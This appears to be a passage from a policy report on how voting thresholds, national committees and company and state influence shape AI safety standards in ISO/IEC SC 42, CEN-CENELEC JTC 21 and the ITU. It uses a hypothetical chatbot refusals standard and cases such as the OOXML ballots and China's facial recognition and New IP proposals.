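| At least two-thirds in favour | 20 | Level 2 |
| No more than a quarter against | 23 | Level 1 |
| No more than one objector | 29 | Level 1 |

SC 42 applies the second and third rules together. A level 2 text gets 20 votes in favour and 10 against, which just meets the two-thirds test but fails the quarter test because 33% of the votes are negative. A level 3 text gets 12 votes out of 30 and fails both.

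The level 2 text can still pass if the votes change. If ten national bodies from outside the committee vote yes, the negative share falls to 10 out of 40, or 25%, which the rule allows. If four of the objectors abstain, it falls to 6 out of 26, or about 23%. Persuading three objectors to accept level 2 would also let the text pass, as lowering the threshold would. The committee could also publish the text unchanged as a Technical Specification, which needs only the two-thirds vote.

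The threshold affects the outcome in steps. Raising it from 16 votes to 20 changes nothing in this committee, and neither does raising it from 23 to 29. SC 42 and an ITU study group would both end up at level 1, although a single country could not block the text in SC 42. Even if the model is right, then, two bodies with very different rules may adopt equally weak texts, and comparing their standards would not reveal the effect of the rules.

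### Blocking minorities

Under the quarter rule, a draft needs at least three positive votes for every negative one. It therefore takes 6 countries to block a draft when 20 votes count, 8 when 30 count and 16 when 60 count. The ten countries with the lowest ceilings can block any draft they all oppose as long as fewer than 40 votes count.

This matters for SC 42's joint projects with other committees, including its work on testing. According to slides from JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, ISO's technical management board clarified in 2026 how to count these ballots. Only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds test, and the partner committee's P-members count only towards the quarter test. The partner's members could therefore supply the ten extra votes that let the level 2 text pass, or the extra negative votes that defeat a text the lead committee supports.

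Members of a blocking minority may object to a draft for different reasons. If 22 countries vote for a test, four vote against it because it costs too much, and four because its prompts are too easy, the draft fails. The vote count doesn't show whether a weaker or a stricter draft would get more votes, so the committee has to work that out from the comments.

Strict countries can block drafts too. The model assumes that a country with a ceiling of level 4 will vote for a level 1 text, but it might fear that a weak international standard would make it harder to demand more at home. If the 12 countries with ceilings of level 3 or 4 refuse the level 1 text, it gets 18 votes and fails under SC 42's rules. Level 2 still fails because ten other countries oppose it, so the committee adopts nothing. A simple majority rule would have passed the level 1 text, so in this case the higher threshold prevents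 a weak standard but does not produce a strict one.

### The alternative to agreement

The strictest requirement a country will accept also depends on what it expects to happen if the vote fails. In SC 42 the result may be no standard. In Europe the Commission can write common specifications, so a country that would otherwise accept only level 1 might vote for level 2 to avoid a level 3 text written by officials. European standards could then be stricter than ISO ones even under the same voting rules, because the law makes a failed vote worse for countries that want weaker requirements.

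Economists often study the opposite case, in which everyone wants a standard but disagrees about which one. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models this as a war of attrition between two sponsors. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. They cannot pay each other or combine the proposals, so the contest continues until one gives in. Winning is worth more to a sponsor with a better proposal, but giving in is worth the same whatever the proposal's quality. The sponsor with the better proposal therefore holds out longer and wins.

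The drawback is delay, which grows with vested interest. Vested interest is the extra benefit a sponsor gets from winning, as a share of what it would get from losing. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in Farrell and Simcoe's model a sponsor whose proposal has quality q gives in after −(v/r) ln(1 − q²) years, where v is vested interest and r is the annual discount rate. With a discount rate of 10%, a sponsor whose proposal has a quality of 0.5 holds out for about 2.9 years if winning is worth twice as much as losing (v = 1). If winning is worth only 25% more, it holds out for less than nine months.

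A neutral participant can often improve on this result without knowing which proposal is better. It lets the sponsors compete for a while so that weak proposals drop out, then picks one at random if both remain. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that neutral members can do this when a standards body requires only a supermajority and they hold the deciding votes. They cannot do it under unanimity, because either sponsor can hold out indefinitely.

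This model fits a dispute over which 1,000 prompts to use in the refusals test better than a dispute over whether to have a test. When the dispute is over prompts, a high threshold mainly delays the decision. But a country that wants no test can gain from the delay itself, because ISO cancels projects that run out of time. Its power to delay is limited, since the chair can overrule sustained opposition and send the draft to a ballot. Farrell and Simcoe also point out that participants can start again after a process fails, although in SC 42 that would require another vote on a new proposal.

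### Delay at the IETF

The best evidence on delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which each group's chair judges. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) collected 2,601 drafts that IETF groups started between 1993 and 2003, when the internet became a large commercial market.

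Slow progress could mean that the technology was difficult. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with informational and experimental documents, which go through the same publication process, often in the same groups. Companies have much less reason to fight over these documents because the IETF does not endorse them. Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 days for the other documents.

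Simcoe then measured how commercial each group was by the share of company addresses on its mailing list in the year before a draft first appeared. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on the other documents. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies a delay of around eight months.

The comparison is imperfect because authors can move a controversial draft off the standards track. Simcoe tried to correct for this by using the number of words such as "must" and "should" in the first version to estimate the authors' original choice of track. A more important limitation for the strictness model is that the IETF kept the same consensus rule throughout, and Simcoe measured time, not the content of the standards. The process became slower as companies had more to gain or lose, so the study is better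 evidence for commercial interest as a rival explanation than for the effect of thresholds.

Delay may also lead to better standards. In Simcoe's theoretical model, proposals improve while the committee argues. This benefit may disappear if members reach agreement through technical compromises that make the design worse.

### Who casts the deciding votes

The strictness model assumes that the members whose votes decide the result want weaker requirements than the drafters do. If they want stricter ones, a higher threshold could make the text stricter. For example, a chatbot developer that needs the votes of a few sceptical hospitals may have to add a test that it would have left out if it needed only a simple majority.

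Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found a pattern that fits this possibility. They scored 59 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics, on how far each favoured sponsors, the companies that own the technology, over users. A body scored higher if it was a special interest group, admitted only companies, used majority voting or was relatively new. Practitioners told them that bodies using consensus or a supermajority were much less likely to endorse a standard than those using majority voting. Bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free licences for their patents.

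The voting rule was only one of four parts of the score, so this result does not isolate its effect. Sponsors can also choose between bodies, and the study's theory predicts that companies with less attractive technology will go to a more demanding body and offer more concessions. These concessions are also about patents, not safety. Still, the finding shows that a body where approval is difficult may get more concessions from the companies that seek it.

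Spulber (2016), in *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, argues that voting rules often matter less than they appear to. In the model, suppliers, producers, distributors and inventors vote on a standard and then trade with each other. A large group has more votes but less market power, because its members compete with each other, and the reverse is true of a small group. Because voters anticipate what they will earn from trading, they choose the efficient standard under a wide range of voting rules. Stricter rules are useful mainly when members of the same group disagree or when patents are involved.

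Qualcomm, which earns much of its income from patents, helped fund the research. The model is also a poor guide to safety requirements because none of its four groups represents people who are harmed by a product but neither buy nor sell it, such as someone defrauded with a chatbot's help. A standard can be efficient for everyone who votes and still leave that person unprotected. In SC 42, the voters are countries, so market power can offset voting power only through the companies that influence each country's position.

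The effect of giving one group more control may also reverse as that control grows. *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations* (Fiedler, Larrain Aylwin and Prüfer, 2023) found that a greater formal role for implementers, the companies that build products to a standard, raises industry profits and welfare up to a point and then lowers them. If safety follows a similar pattern, a body could do badly on it with either too few or too many implementers among its voters.

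Other research examines what happens before countries vote. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied influence in ISO and IEC by surveying American and European companies. They argued that European countries benefit from having one main national standards body that passes on information early and presents a single position, while the American system, with its many competing organisations, fits less well with the international one. Their evidence is largely companies' own accounts of their influence. Still, if Büthe and Mattli are right, countries with equal votes can differ greatly in their power over a text, which the strictness model cannot explain.

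### Why drafts pass easily

One objection to the strictness model is that standards often pass by a wide margin. IEEE 7000, for example, won 93% approval when it needed 75%. If few drafts come close to failing, the threshold might seem irrelevant, and the people who write the text would have the real influence.

The model also predicts wide margins if drafters know the ceilings. A working group that expects ten countries to reject a process requirement can leave it out, submit a level 1 text and win all 30 votes. The threshold has then determined the result even though nobody voted no. But the vote could also be unanimous because the group never wanted a process requirement, and final ballots alone can't show which explanation is right. Earlier drafts and comments could, if they showed that a group expected too many negative votes and therefore deleted a requirement that most members supported.

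SC 42 can face pressure to accommodate objectors beyond what the voting threshold requires. ISO/IEC tell committees to make every attempt to resolve negative votes, even on a draft that has passed the enquiry ballot. A group whose draft passed with 24 votes in favour and 6 against may still soften a clause to satisfy some of the six. The effective threshold is then higher than 75%, by an amount that depends on the convenor's patience and the time left.

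The model identifies the strictest text that can pass, but every weaker text can pass too, so the outcome also depends on which text the drafter submits. Under a simple majority, the 30 countries would accept level 1 or level 2, and a project leader who prefers level 1 can submit only that.

### Trades and narrower rules

Countries can also trade votes, which the model does not allow. Four of the ten objectors might abstain on the refusals standard in return for support for a data format they want. The level 2 text would then pass with 20 votes to 6. Farrell and Simcoe note that such deals can break down when the two votes happen at different times. A country that abstains in March has to trust the others to return the favour in November, by which time their delegates or national positions may have changed.

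Trading also favours participants who have something to offer. At the IETF, Simcoe found that proposals by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, and suggested that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A company can offer a cheaper patent licence or change its product plans, while a university researcher who wants a stricter safety test usually has less to trade.

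Countries can also compromise on which products a rule covers. Suppose the committee limits a level 3 test to chatbots designed for children. The 12 countries that accept tests still vote yes, and the eight with a ceiling of level 2 might join them because the test would affect few of their companies. If four of the level 1 countries agree for the same reason, the draft passes 24 to 6, even though the same test for all chatbots would get only 12 votes.

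This text requires more of fewer companies, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter than a process requirement for every chatbot. The four levels also don't run from least to most burdensome. A developer might accept level 3 but reject level 2 because it would rather spend an afternoon running 1,000 prompts through its chatbot than document its risk assessment for an auditor. When countries' preferences differ in this way, they can't be ranked on a single scale, and the result depends heavily on which combination the drafters propose.

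### Strict rules that hurt competitors

Companies do not always want weak rules. If a safety evaluation costs $200,000 for each new model, a developer that earns $1 billion a year spends 0.02% of its annual revenue on each evaluation, while one that earns $2 million spends 10%. The larger company may support the test because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Farrell and Simcoe cite press reports of companies using standards bodies to hold back rivals' technologies.

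This is consistent with the model, since it only raises some countries' ceilings, but it means that heavy commercial participation need not lead to weak texts. It is also a reason to be careful about treating strictness as a benefit. A large developer would prefer a test that its own chatbot already passes, and that test might reveal little about the risks that matter most. A committee with a high threshold could stop such a test more easily, because countries with smaller developers could form a blocking minority.

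### Blocking bad requirements and gaining users

A high threshold also protects against mistaken requirements. If 16 countries insisted on a 98% refusal limit with no limit on refusals of harmless questions, a simple-majority rule would let them impose it, and useful chatbots would fail the requirement. Under SC 42's rules, eight countries with good technical objections could stop it. A high threshold is therefore more valuable when the committee is uncertain whether a requirement works, as it often will be with AI tests.

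Defenders of consensus also argue that it leads more people to use the resulting standard. An older edition of ISO's procedures called consensus "a necessary condition" for standards that people will accept and use widely. This is plausible for voluntary standards, since a country that loses an ISO vote does not have to adopt the text, and its companies can ignore it.

Wide use of a weak standard may achieve little for safety, however. If a simple majority adopts the level 2 text and the ten objectors ignore it, companies in 20 countries have to assess the risks of bad refusals. The level 1 text might reach all 30 countries without requiring any assessment. The level 2 text would do more for safety unless most of the large chatbot developers were based in the ten objecting countries, in which case it would miss most of the systems it was meant to cover. In CEN the objectors would have to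 adopt the text as a national standard anyway, so uptake is a weaker reason for CEN to require near-unanimity than for ISO.

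## Who decides how a country votes?

The 30-country model gave each country a ceiling, the strictest text it would accept. In practice, a country's mirror committee sets that ceiling, and most of its members work for employers with a view on the draft. The government may have little involvement, because a country's ISO member can be a private body (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Of the 35 European national standards bodies that answered a survey for *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 48% were government agencies, mostly in smaller countries and in central and eastern Europe, and the rest were private.

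### Four ways to reach a national position

The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China all vote in SC 42, but they prepare their votes differently.

| Country | Who may join the committee | Cost | How it decides | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (ANSI, through INCITS) | Organisations with a direct interest and a presence in the country | Annual fee for each organisation | Ballot, with one vote per organisation | Agencies join as ordinary members |
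| United Kingdom (BSI) | People whom companies, trade associations, universities or charities nominate | No fee | Consensus | Departments can nominate members |
| Germany (DIN) | Experts whom interested organisations send | Usually an annual contribution, with exemptions | Consensus | Ministries can send experts and fund participation |
| China (SAC) | Members whom SAC approves, from companies, institutes, universities and agencies | Employers usually cover their members' costs | The committee prepares a position and SAC submits the vote | SAC is itself a government agency |

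The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, runs INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards. In China, an institute under the industry ministry runs the committee that follows SC 42.

Suppose each country's committee has 20 member organisations, of which 14 support the refusals standard with its 98% limit and six, all chatbot developers, oppose it. If the committee decides by counting votes, 14 may be enough for the country to vote yes. If it works by consensus, the six developers can keep objecting until the country abstains or asks SC 42 to drop the limit. In China, SAC makes the final decision, so the government's view of the limit could matter more than the 14 to 6 split.

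An objector in a national committee can therefore affect the international result without persuading the committee to vote against a draft. When only SC 42's 49 P-members vote, 13 negative votes defeat a draft, but ten are enough if 12 members abstain because their committees cannot agree.

### Companies in several committees

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) is the most detailed public count of the people behind European AI standards. The campaign group searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they worked in JTC 21, or whom others described as taking part. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

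More than half of the company experts worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person in the sample. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, including several each at Microsoft and IBM. All four experts from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and those lists include few members from civil society. More than half of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French national body, came from industry, and 4% came from civil society. BSI's committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members were from industry, and branches of Philips outnumbered civil society organisations.

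These figures probably understate the influence of large firms, because many members do little. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

A multinational can also join the committee of every country where it has an office. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert from one country defend a comment by another country's expert who worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but usually has time to help form it.

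Influential companies do not always get the result they want. According to an anonymous expert who worked in both committees, large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's quality management standard. The dispute delayed the European project by more than a year, but JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The Commission had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, which probably mattered more than how many seats each side had. When JTC 21 proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a separate European standard, 21 national bodies approved, none disapproved and five abstained, according to ETUC.

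The same expert said that ISO/IEC standards often contained only recommendations because of lobbying by technology companies. This is the most direct testimony that company influence weakens the texts, but it comes from one unnamed person, and outsiders cannot check it without the drafts and comments.

### Two counts that disagree

Other evidence suggests the opposite. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed the committee's participants in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results showed that more than half of the experts came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

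How consultants are classified could explain the difference. Industry makes up 55% of the campaign group's sample if its 24 consultants are counted as industry, but only 38% if they are counted as independent experts. It is unclear how the survey classified consultants, who may have no employer but still represent a paying client.

Both counts have other weaknesses. The campaign group's sample may contain too many consultants, because people who sell advice on the AI Act have an incentive to advertise their role on LinkedIn, although the group saw no reason to expect a bias. The sample was also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The survey was voluntary, and unions and charities that care about representation may have been keener to answer. The survey's full results are on a platform open only to participants.

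In its answers to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) described inclusiveness as a priority. It accepted that most participants came from industry, but argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge. It also said that JTC 21 had clearly more civil society experts than committees working on other safety laws. Even if JTC 21 is unusually open for its field, only two of the 89 members of the British committee that helps decide how it votes are from civil society.

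### Who pays the expert?

A list of participants and their employers would settle most of this disagreement, but JTC 21's platform does not record employers, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other. In meetings, participants usually learn only an expert's name and country. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly.

ISO and IEC ask for somewhat more. According to Bonde's *Women in ICT Standardisation*, their codes of conduct tell participants to declare actual and potential conflicts of interest. These declarations go to colleagues and are not a public record, unlike the lists of balloters that IEEE supplies.

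Disclosure would also help the committees. An expert with long experience of AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and give much the same opinion, and had later realised that these people shared a line manager. A chair who doesn't know that participants work for the same company may mistake its view for agreement among seven countries.

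### Small firms, unions and consumer groups

EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, a right to take part in European standards work, but they have no vote. The EU pays part of their costs, with average annual grants ranging from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, according to the European Commission. The grants cover every subject they work on, from machinery to toys.

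Their influence comes mainly from drafting. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk management standard. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all five working groups. But when a draft reaches a ballot, these organisations depend on national bodies, so they also try to get allies into mirror committees. ETUC reported that in early 2025 ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries to prepare them for this work.

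Such recruits face several obstacles. Most experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also mentions a lack of awareness. One non-profit expert said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) adds that weaker European participants may lose further influence when ISO and IEC lead the drafting, because experts then come from all over the world.

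Fees are only part of the problem, and some countries have removed them. Austria, Ireland and Cyprus let everyone join technical committees free of charge, France and Denmark waive fees for academics and civil society, and Germany has a scheme that funds participation. Yet 35% of the organisations that answered the peer review's questionnaire in late 2023 knew of nothing their national body did to promote access. The questionnaire went to organisations already in reach of the standards system, so awareness elsewhere is probably lower. About 90% of the national bodies said they tracked which groups took part, but 60% had no remedy when a group was missing.

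The JTC 21 task group tried to improve inclusiveness. It began in January 2023 as a joint initiative of Small Business Standards and ETUC, and ETUC has chaired it since. It publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and planned indicators for working groups to monitor their own inclusiveness, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024). Its 2025 survey asked about nationality, gender and the interests people represented, and the group planned to compare the answers with attendance at plenaries (ETUC, 2025). The survey also asked about experience, available time and knowledge of fundamental rights.

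The public has learned little from it. JTC 21 circulated the results internally in August 2025, and ETUC promised a summary in the next newsletter, but the November issue did not contain one. In December, ETUC reported that the group had presented its findings and proposals to the plenary in Copenhagen, but gave no figures. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that meeting, so about a third of CEN's 34 members had nobody registered.

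Some gaps come less from exclusion than from a shortage of willing people. In a slide from *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who convenes the JTC 21 working group on engineering aspects, asked for more input on datasets. He told readers to get their national body to nominate them, or to email him papers and suggestions. A researcher can therefore influence a text without joining a committee, provided the convenor is receptive.

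### Countries outside the richer economies

China and India are P-members of SC 42, and India hosted its plenary in April 2025. Developing countries make up more than a third of the committee, but its 75 P-members and O-members are fewer than half of ISO's more than 170 national members. Members outside the committee can take part only in the late ballots.

Participation in the parent committee has expanded similarly. The summary of the November 2021 plenary lists Argentina and Brazil among the P-members, with South Africa the only one from Africa (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2021). By May 2025, the listed P-members also included Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ecuador and Indonesia, while Ethiopia, Libya, Rwanda and Peru were listed as O-members (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). These lists cover particular meetings, so they are only a rough guide to membership and don't show how often a country comments.

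The workload is a serious deterrent to participation. If each of SC 42's 61 active projects takes three years and needs a proposal ballot, a committee draft consultation and two late ballots, a P-member has to respond to about 80 ballots and consultations a year. A national body with two staff for all of information technology would struggle to read the drafts, let alone gather local experts to discuss them. It risks losing P-member status for missing ballots, or casting negative votes that do not count because nobody had time to write technical comments.

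Travel is another cost. ETUC reported that no contributor to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person, although a funded European organisation backs the newsletter. The Canadian national body has pressed SC 42 to make joining easier, and in 2025 the committee surveyed its members on how they recruit and keep participants.

A country that does vote may have nobody who builds the systems being standardized. Its position then depends heavily on whoever offers advice, such as a regional partner, a university or the local office of a multinational. Reliance on advice from multinationals' local offices became a public controversy in 2007.

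### The OOXML ballots

That controversy concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format that Microsoft Office uses. Ecma International, an industry standards body, had approved it in December 2006 and submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, to JTC 1's fast track. JTC 1 had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Governments were beginning to ask for open document formats, so Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to want ISO approval too.

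The draft faced the double test that SC 42's enquiry drafts face today.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour (two-thirds needed) | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against (25% allowed) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Result | Failed both parts | Passed both parts |

About a dozen countries became P-members in the months before the first ballot, including Cyprus, Jamaica, Malta and Pakistan. Most voted yes. Their votes raised support among P-members from around a third to more than half, which was still not enough to pass.

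The same thing happened inside some national committees. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before the vote and changed the result to yes. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, which the company called a mistake. The Swedish national body annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, leaving Sweden without a position. The American committee on document formats grew from about seven members to more than 20 in 2007. It could not reach the majority needed to make a recommendation, and INCITS's executive board approved the draft instead. Microsoft's opponents, notably IBM, also campaigned.

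Delegates then met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to try to settle countries' objections. They had more than 1,000 proposed responses to comments to consider, but discussed only a minority and voted on most of the rest in a batch. National bodies had 30 days afterwards to change their votes.

The draft passed because seven established P-members switched from no to yes: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Without the previous year's newcomers, about 70% of the P-members' votes would still have been in favour, and the draft would have passed.

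Some of those changes were contested too. Standards Norway voted yes although most of its committee opposed the draft, and the committee's chair asked ISO to suspend the Norwegian vote. A British Unix users' group challenged BSI's decision in the High Court and lost. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over how the Geneva meeting was run. In August 2008 ISO and IEC announced that the appeals had not won the two-thirds support they needed from the technical boards to proceed. They published ISO/IEC 29500 that November.

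For AI standards, the case shows that the double test does not stop a determined company from recruiting voters, both among countries and inside their committees. Open membership made this possible. When any organisation can pay to join and vote, a small charity can take part, but a large company can also bring in its partners.

The OOXML case is not evidence that such tactics weaken safety requirements. OOXML was a data format, the first of the four levels, and its sponsor wanted a standard to pass. A company that dislikes a safety test has less need to recruit new voters, since it can argue against the test in a working group or keep a few mirror committees from agreeing. SC 42's growth from 31 P-members to 49 took five years, much slower than the rush of 2007.

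A repeat would be most likely when SC 42 considers adopting an outside text, because the sponsor already has a finished document and needs only votes. Even if each country's vote stayed secret this time, a dozen new P-members joining shortly before a ballot would be easy to spot, because ISO publishes the membership list.

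## Do state-backed delegations change what is adopted?

A company recruited countries in the OOXML ballots, but governments can also work through companies, which can argue for a national position in bodies where a ministry has one vote or no seat. A delegation is state-backed if a government sets its position, pays its costs or owns its participants' employer. Government officials at the ITU clearly qualify. So do engineers from China Telecom, which the Chinese state owns, although they may mainly want to sell the company's products. Huawei is harder to classify because it describes itself as employee-owned but has signed an ITU proposal with China's industry ministry.

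### Four kinds of influence

| Kind | What it lets a delegation do | Where the rules reward it most |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Argue for a text and make support or opposition look widespread | Groups that draft by consensus, in every body |
| Leadership posts | Judge consensus, plan the agenda and word the draft | SC 42, CEN committees and ITU study groups |
| Volume of proposals | Choose the subjects and supply the first text | ITU study groups, which build drafts from written contributions |
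| Votes | Pass or block a finished text | SC 42, CEN, IEEE and ITU conferences |

China has one vote in SC 42 however many experts it sends, so it gains more by proposing and leading projects and persuading other countries than by enlarging its delegation. On the ITU's traditional route, one government can block a text, so numbers add little to blocking power. They matter more on the alternative route, where blocking takes two governments.

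State-owned companies can join IEEE's entity ballots, and companies with the same owner could each have a vote unless the Standards Board counted them as one. In CEN, a government outside Europe has to work through its companies' offices in member countries.

### China's strategy at home and abroad

The Communist Party's Central Committee and China's State Council issued a national standards strategy in October 2021. They called for China to play a larger role in international standards and to convert more than 85% of them into national standards by 2025. The conversion target brings foreign rules into China, although the country is often described as only exporting its own.

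Several Chinese cities and provinces pay companies that lead the development of an international standard. These payments encourage companies to submit many proposals, some with little commercial value, so a high number of proposals partly reflects the subsidies.

For AI safety, the main domestic committee is TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services are much like the invented refusals standard. A provider must test its system on a set of questions it should refuse and a set it should answer. The system has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. China has written a performance limit, the highest of the four levels, with a safeguard against excessive refusals. But the questions to refuse cover discrimination as well as political subjects such as subversion of state power, so the 95% threshold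 also enforces censorship.

TC260's work on facial data is similarly mixed. A draft it published for comment in April 2021 would require companies to store face data gathered in China only within the country, according to Biometric Update's *China pushes standards for face biometrics and plenty more*. This would protect the data from foreign access while keeping it within reach of the Chinese authorities.

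In July 2025 the Chinese government published an action plan for global AI governance that supports work on safety standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is more detailed. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. The three led a group that included contributors from Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba Cloud and one from BSI. The group worked under the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and its conclusions do not represent any country's position. Rutkowski considered the changes that China, India and Viet Nam requested at Doha to be modest.

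### The facial recognition proposals

China Telecom started the first of two well-documented ITU disputes. *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (ITU, 2017) lists the company as the source of a September 2017 paper that included initial text. In November, ITU's multimedia study group, SG16, registered a project on face recognition in visual surveillance, according to *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (ITU, 2017).

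The work became controversial in December 2019, when Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* used leaked documents to describe proposals from ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom on facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The draft provided for storing people's race and skin colour, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, and the campaign group Article 19 complained that human rights experts were missing from the process. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) connected the proposals to the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. Lawyers argued that the drafts went beyond technical matters into policy, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

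In March 2020 SG16 moved the project to the traditional approval process, and it confirmed the move in June. ITU's public record gives no reason for the switch, which allowed a single government to stop the draft. Experts debated it again that summer and reached no consensus, according to ITU's (2020) summary of the meeting.

Before the next meeting, in April 2021, 19 European states and the EU jointly proposed stopping the project. The United Kingdom made the same request in a separate paper, according to the ITU's list of contributions (2021). The group agreed to end the project.

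Other surveillance standards went ahead. In the summer of 2020, the same experts finished texts on software-defined cameras, mobile surveillance units and signalling between surveillance systems. In April 2021, while work on face recognition was failing, they completed three more, on camera protocols, edge computing for surveillance and a test specification for surveillance networks. They also started projects on intelligent cameras and the security of surveillance systems, according to ITU (2021). Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) mentions that the ITU had accepted a smart street light standard from ZTE and China Mobile in June 2019, and that the standard reflected a ZTE product.

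A vehicle recognition project stayed on the faster, alternative route. Both editors of the face recognition draft were among its three editors, and it was still open in September 2024, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018). Dahua, Huawei and China Telecom supported another draft on the same route. This draft would define how systems exchange "recognition information" such as images and structured descriptions. ITU's *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems* shows that SG16 carried it into the next study period.

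The European objection also had no effect on Chinese domestic standards. In November 2020 China passed a standard that classifies faces by skin colour, due to take effect the month after the ITU project ended. The facial recognition company Yitu helped write it, according to a report by the research firm IPVM described in Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. China did not need the ITU to set rules for its own police, but ITU approval might have helped Chinese companies sell the same systems abroad.

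### New IP

In the second dispute, Chinese organisations wanted to move a subject into the ITU as well as change its content. The IETF, which has no national votes, maintains the internet protocol. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed a new network design called New IP to TSAG, the group that advises ITU-T between assemblies. According to ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators, they wanted the next assembly to give ITU-T a leading role in the work. *Internet Evolution Approaches* (Badran, 2022) traces the groundwork to a focus group that ITU-T created in February 2018.

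The plan alarmed Western companies and governments. *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control*, from the American industry association TIA, warned that the plan could let governments control online information. In July 2020 Huawei renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks" and presented it as a way to connect many specialised networks. The Internet Society considered the substance unchanged.

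TSAG discussed the plan that September, and ITU's *Report of the sixth TSAG meeting* (2020) records in unusual detail who took which side. Twenty-three European governments, the European Commission and two industry bodies argued in a joint paper that the ITU should first show what current networks could not do, and that the IETF should lead on the internet's architecture. The United States, Canada and Japan supported them. Huawei, China Telecom and China Mobile asked for discussion to continue, and Russia argued that new protocols were within ITU-T's mandate. The report concluded that "consensus was elusive".

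Two study groups were responsible for the decision in December. Ten African countries, including Nigeria, Tanzania and Zambia, supported the proposed work in a paper to SG13, the group on future networks. Twenty-two European countries submitted a joint response to New IP and similar proposals. The United States, Canada and Japan sent their own papers (ITU, 2020).

In the other group, SG11, members could not agree on the text of the new study topics or on whether to create them. The group could have consulted all member states, but there was no consensus on doing that or on continuing the discussion, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting* (2020). Because the group needed consensus, the African supporters had no chance to outvote the Europeans. It is unclear whether a majority of ITU's members would have backed the work.

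Both groups rejected the new topics and stopped discussing New IP until at least the 2022 assembly. Parts of it then came back in new proposals, and opponents had to read each one and object again. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns*, a message on a network operators' mailing list, cites a 2022 proposal to require "intrinsic security" in the assembly's resolution on cybersecurity and another to add "IPv6+" to a resolution on internet addresses.

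### The American, European and British approaches

The American government has traditionally left standards to companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape facial recognition and surveillance standards in international bodies. It told the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in those bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

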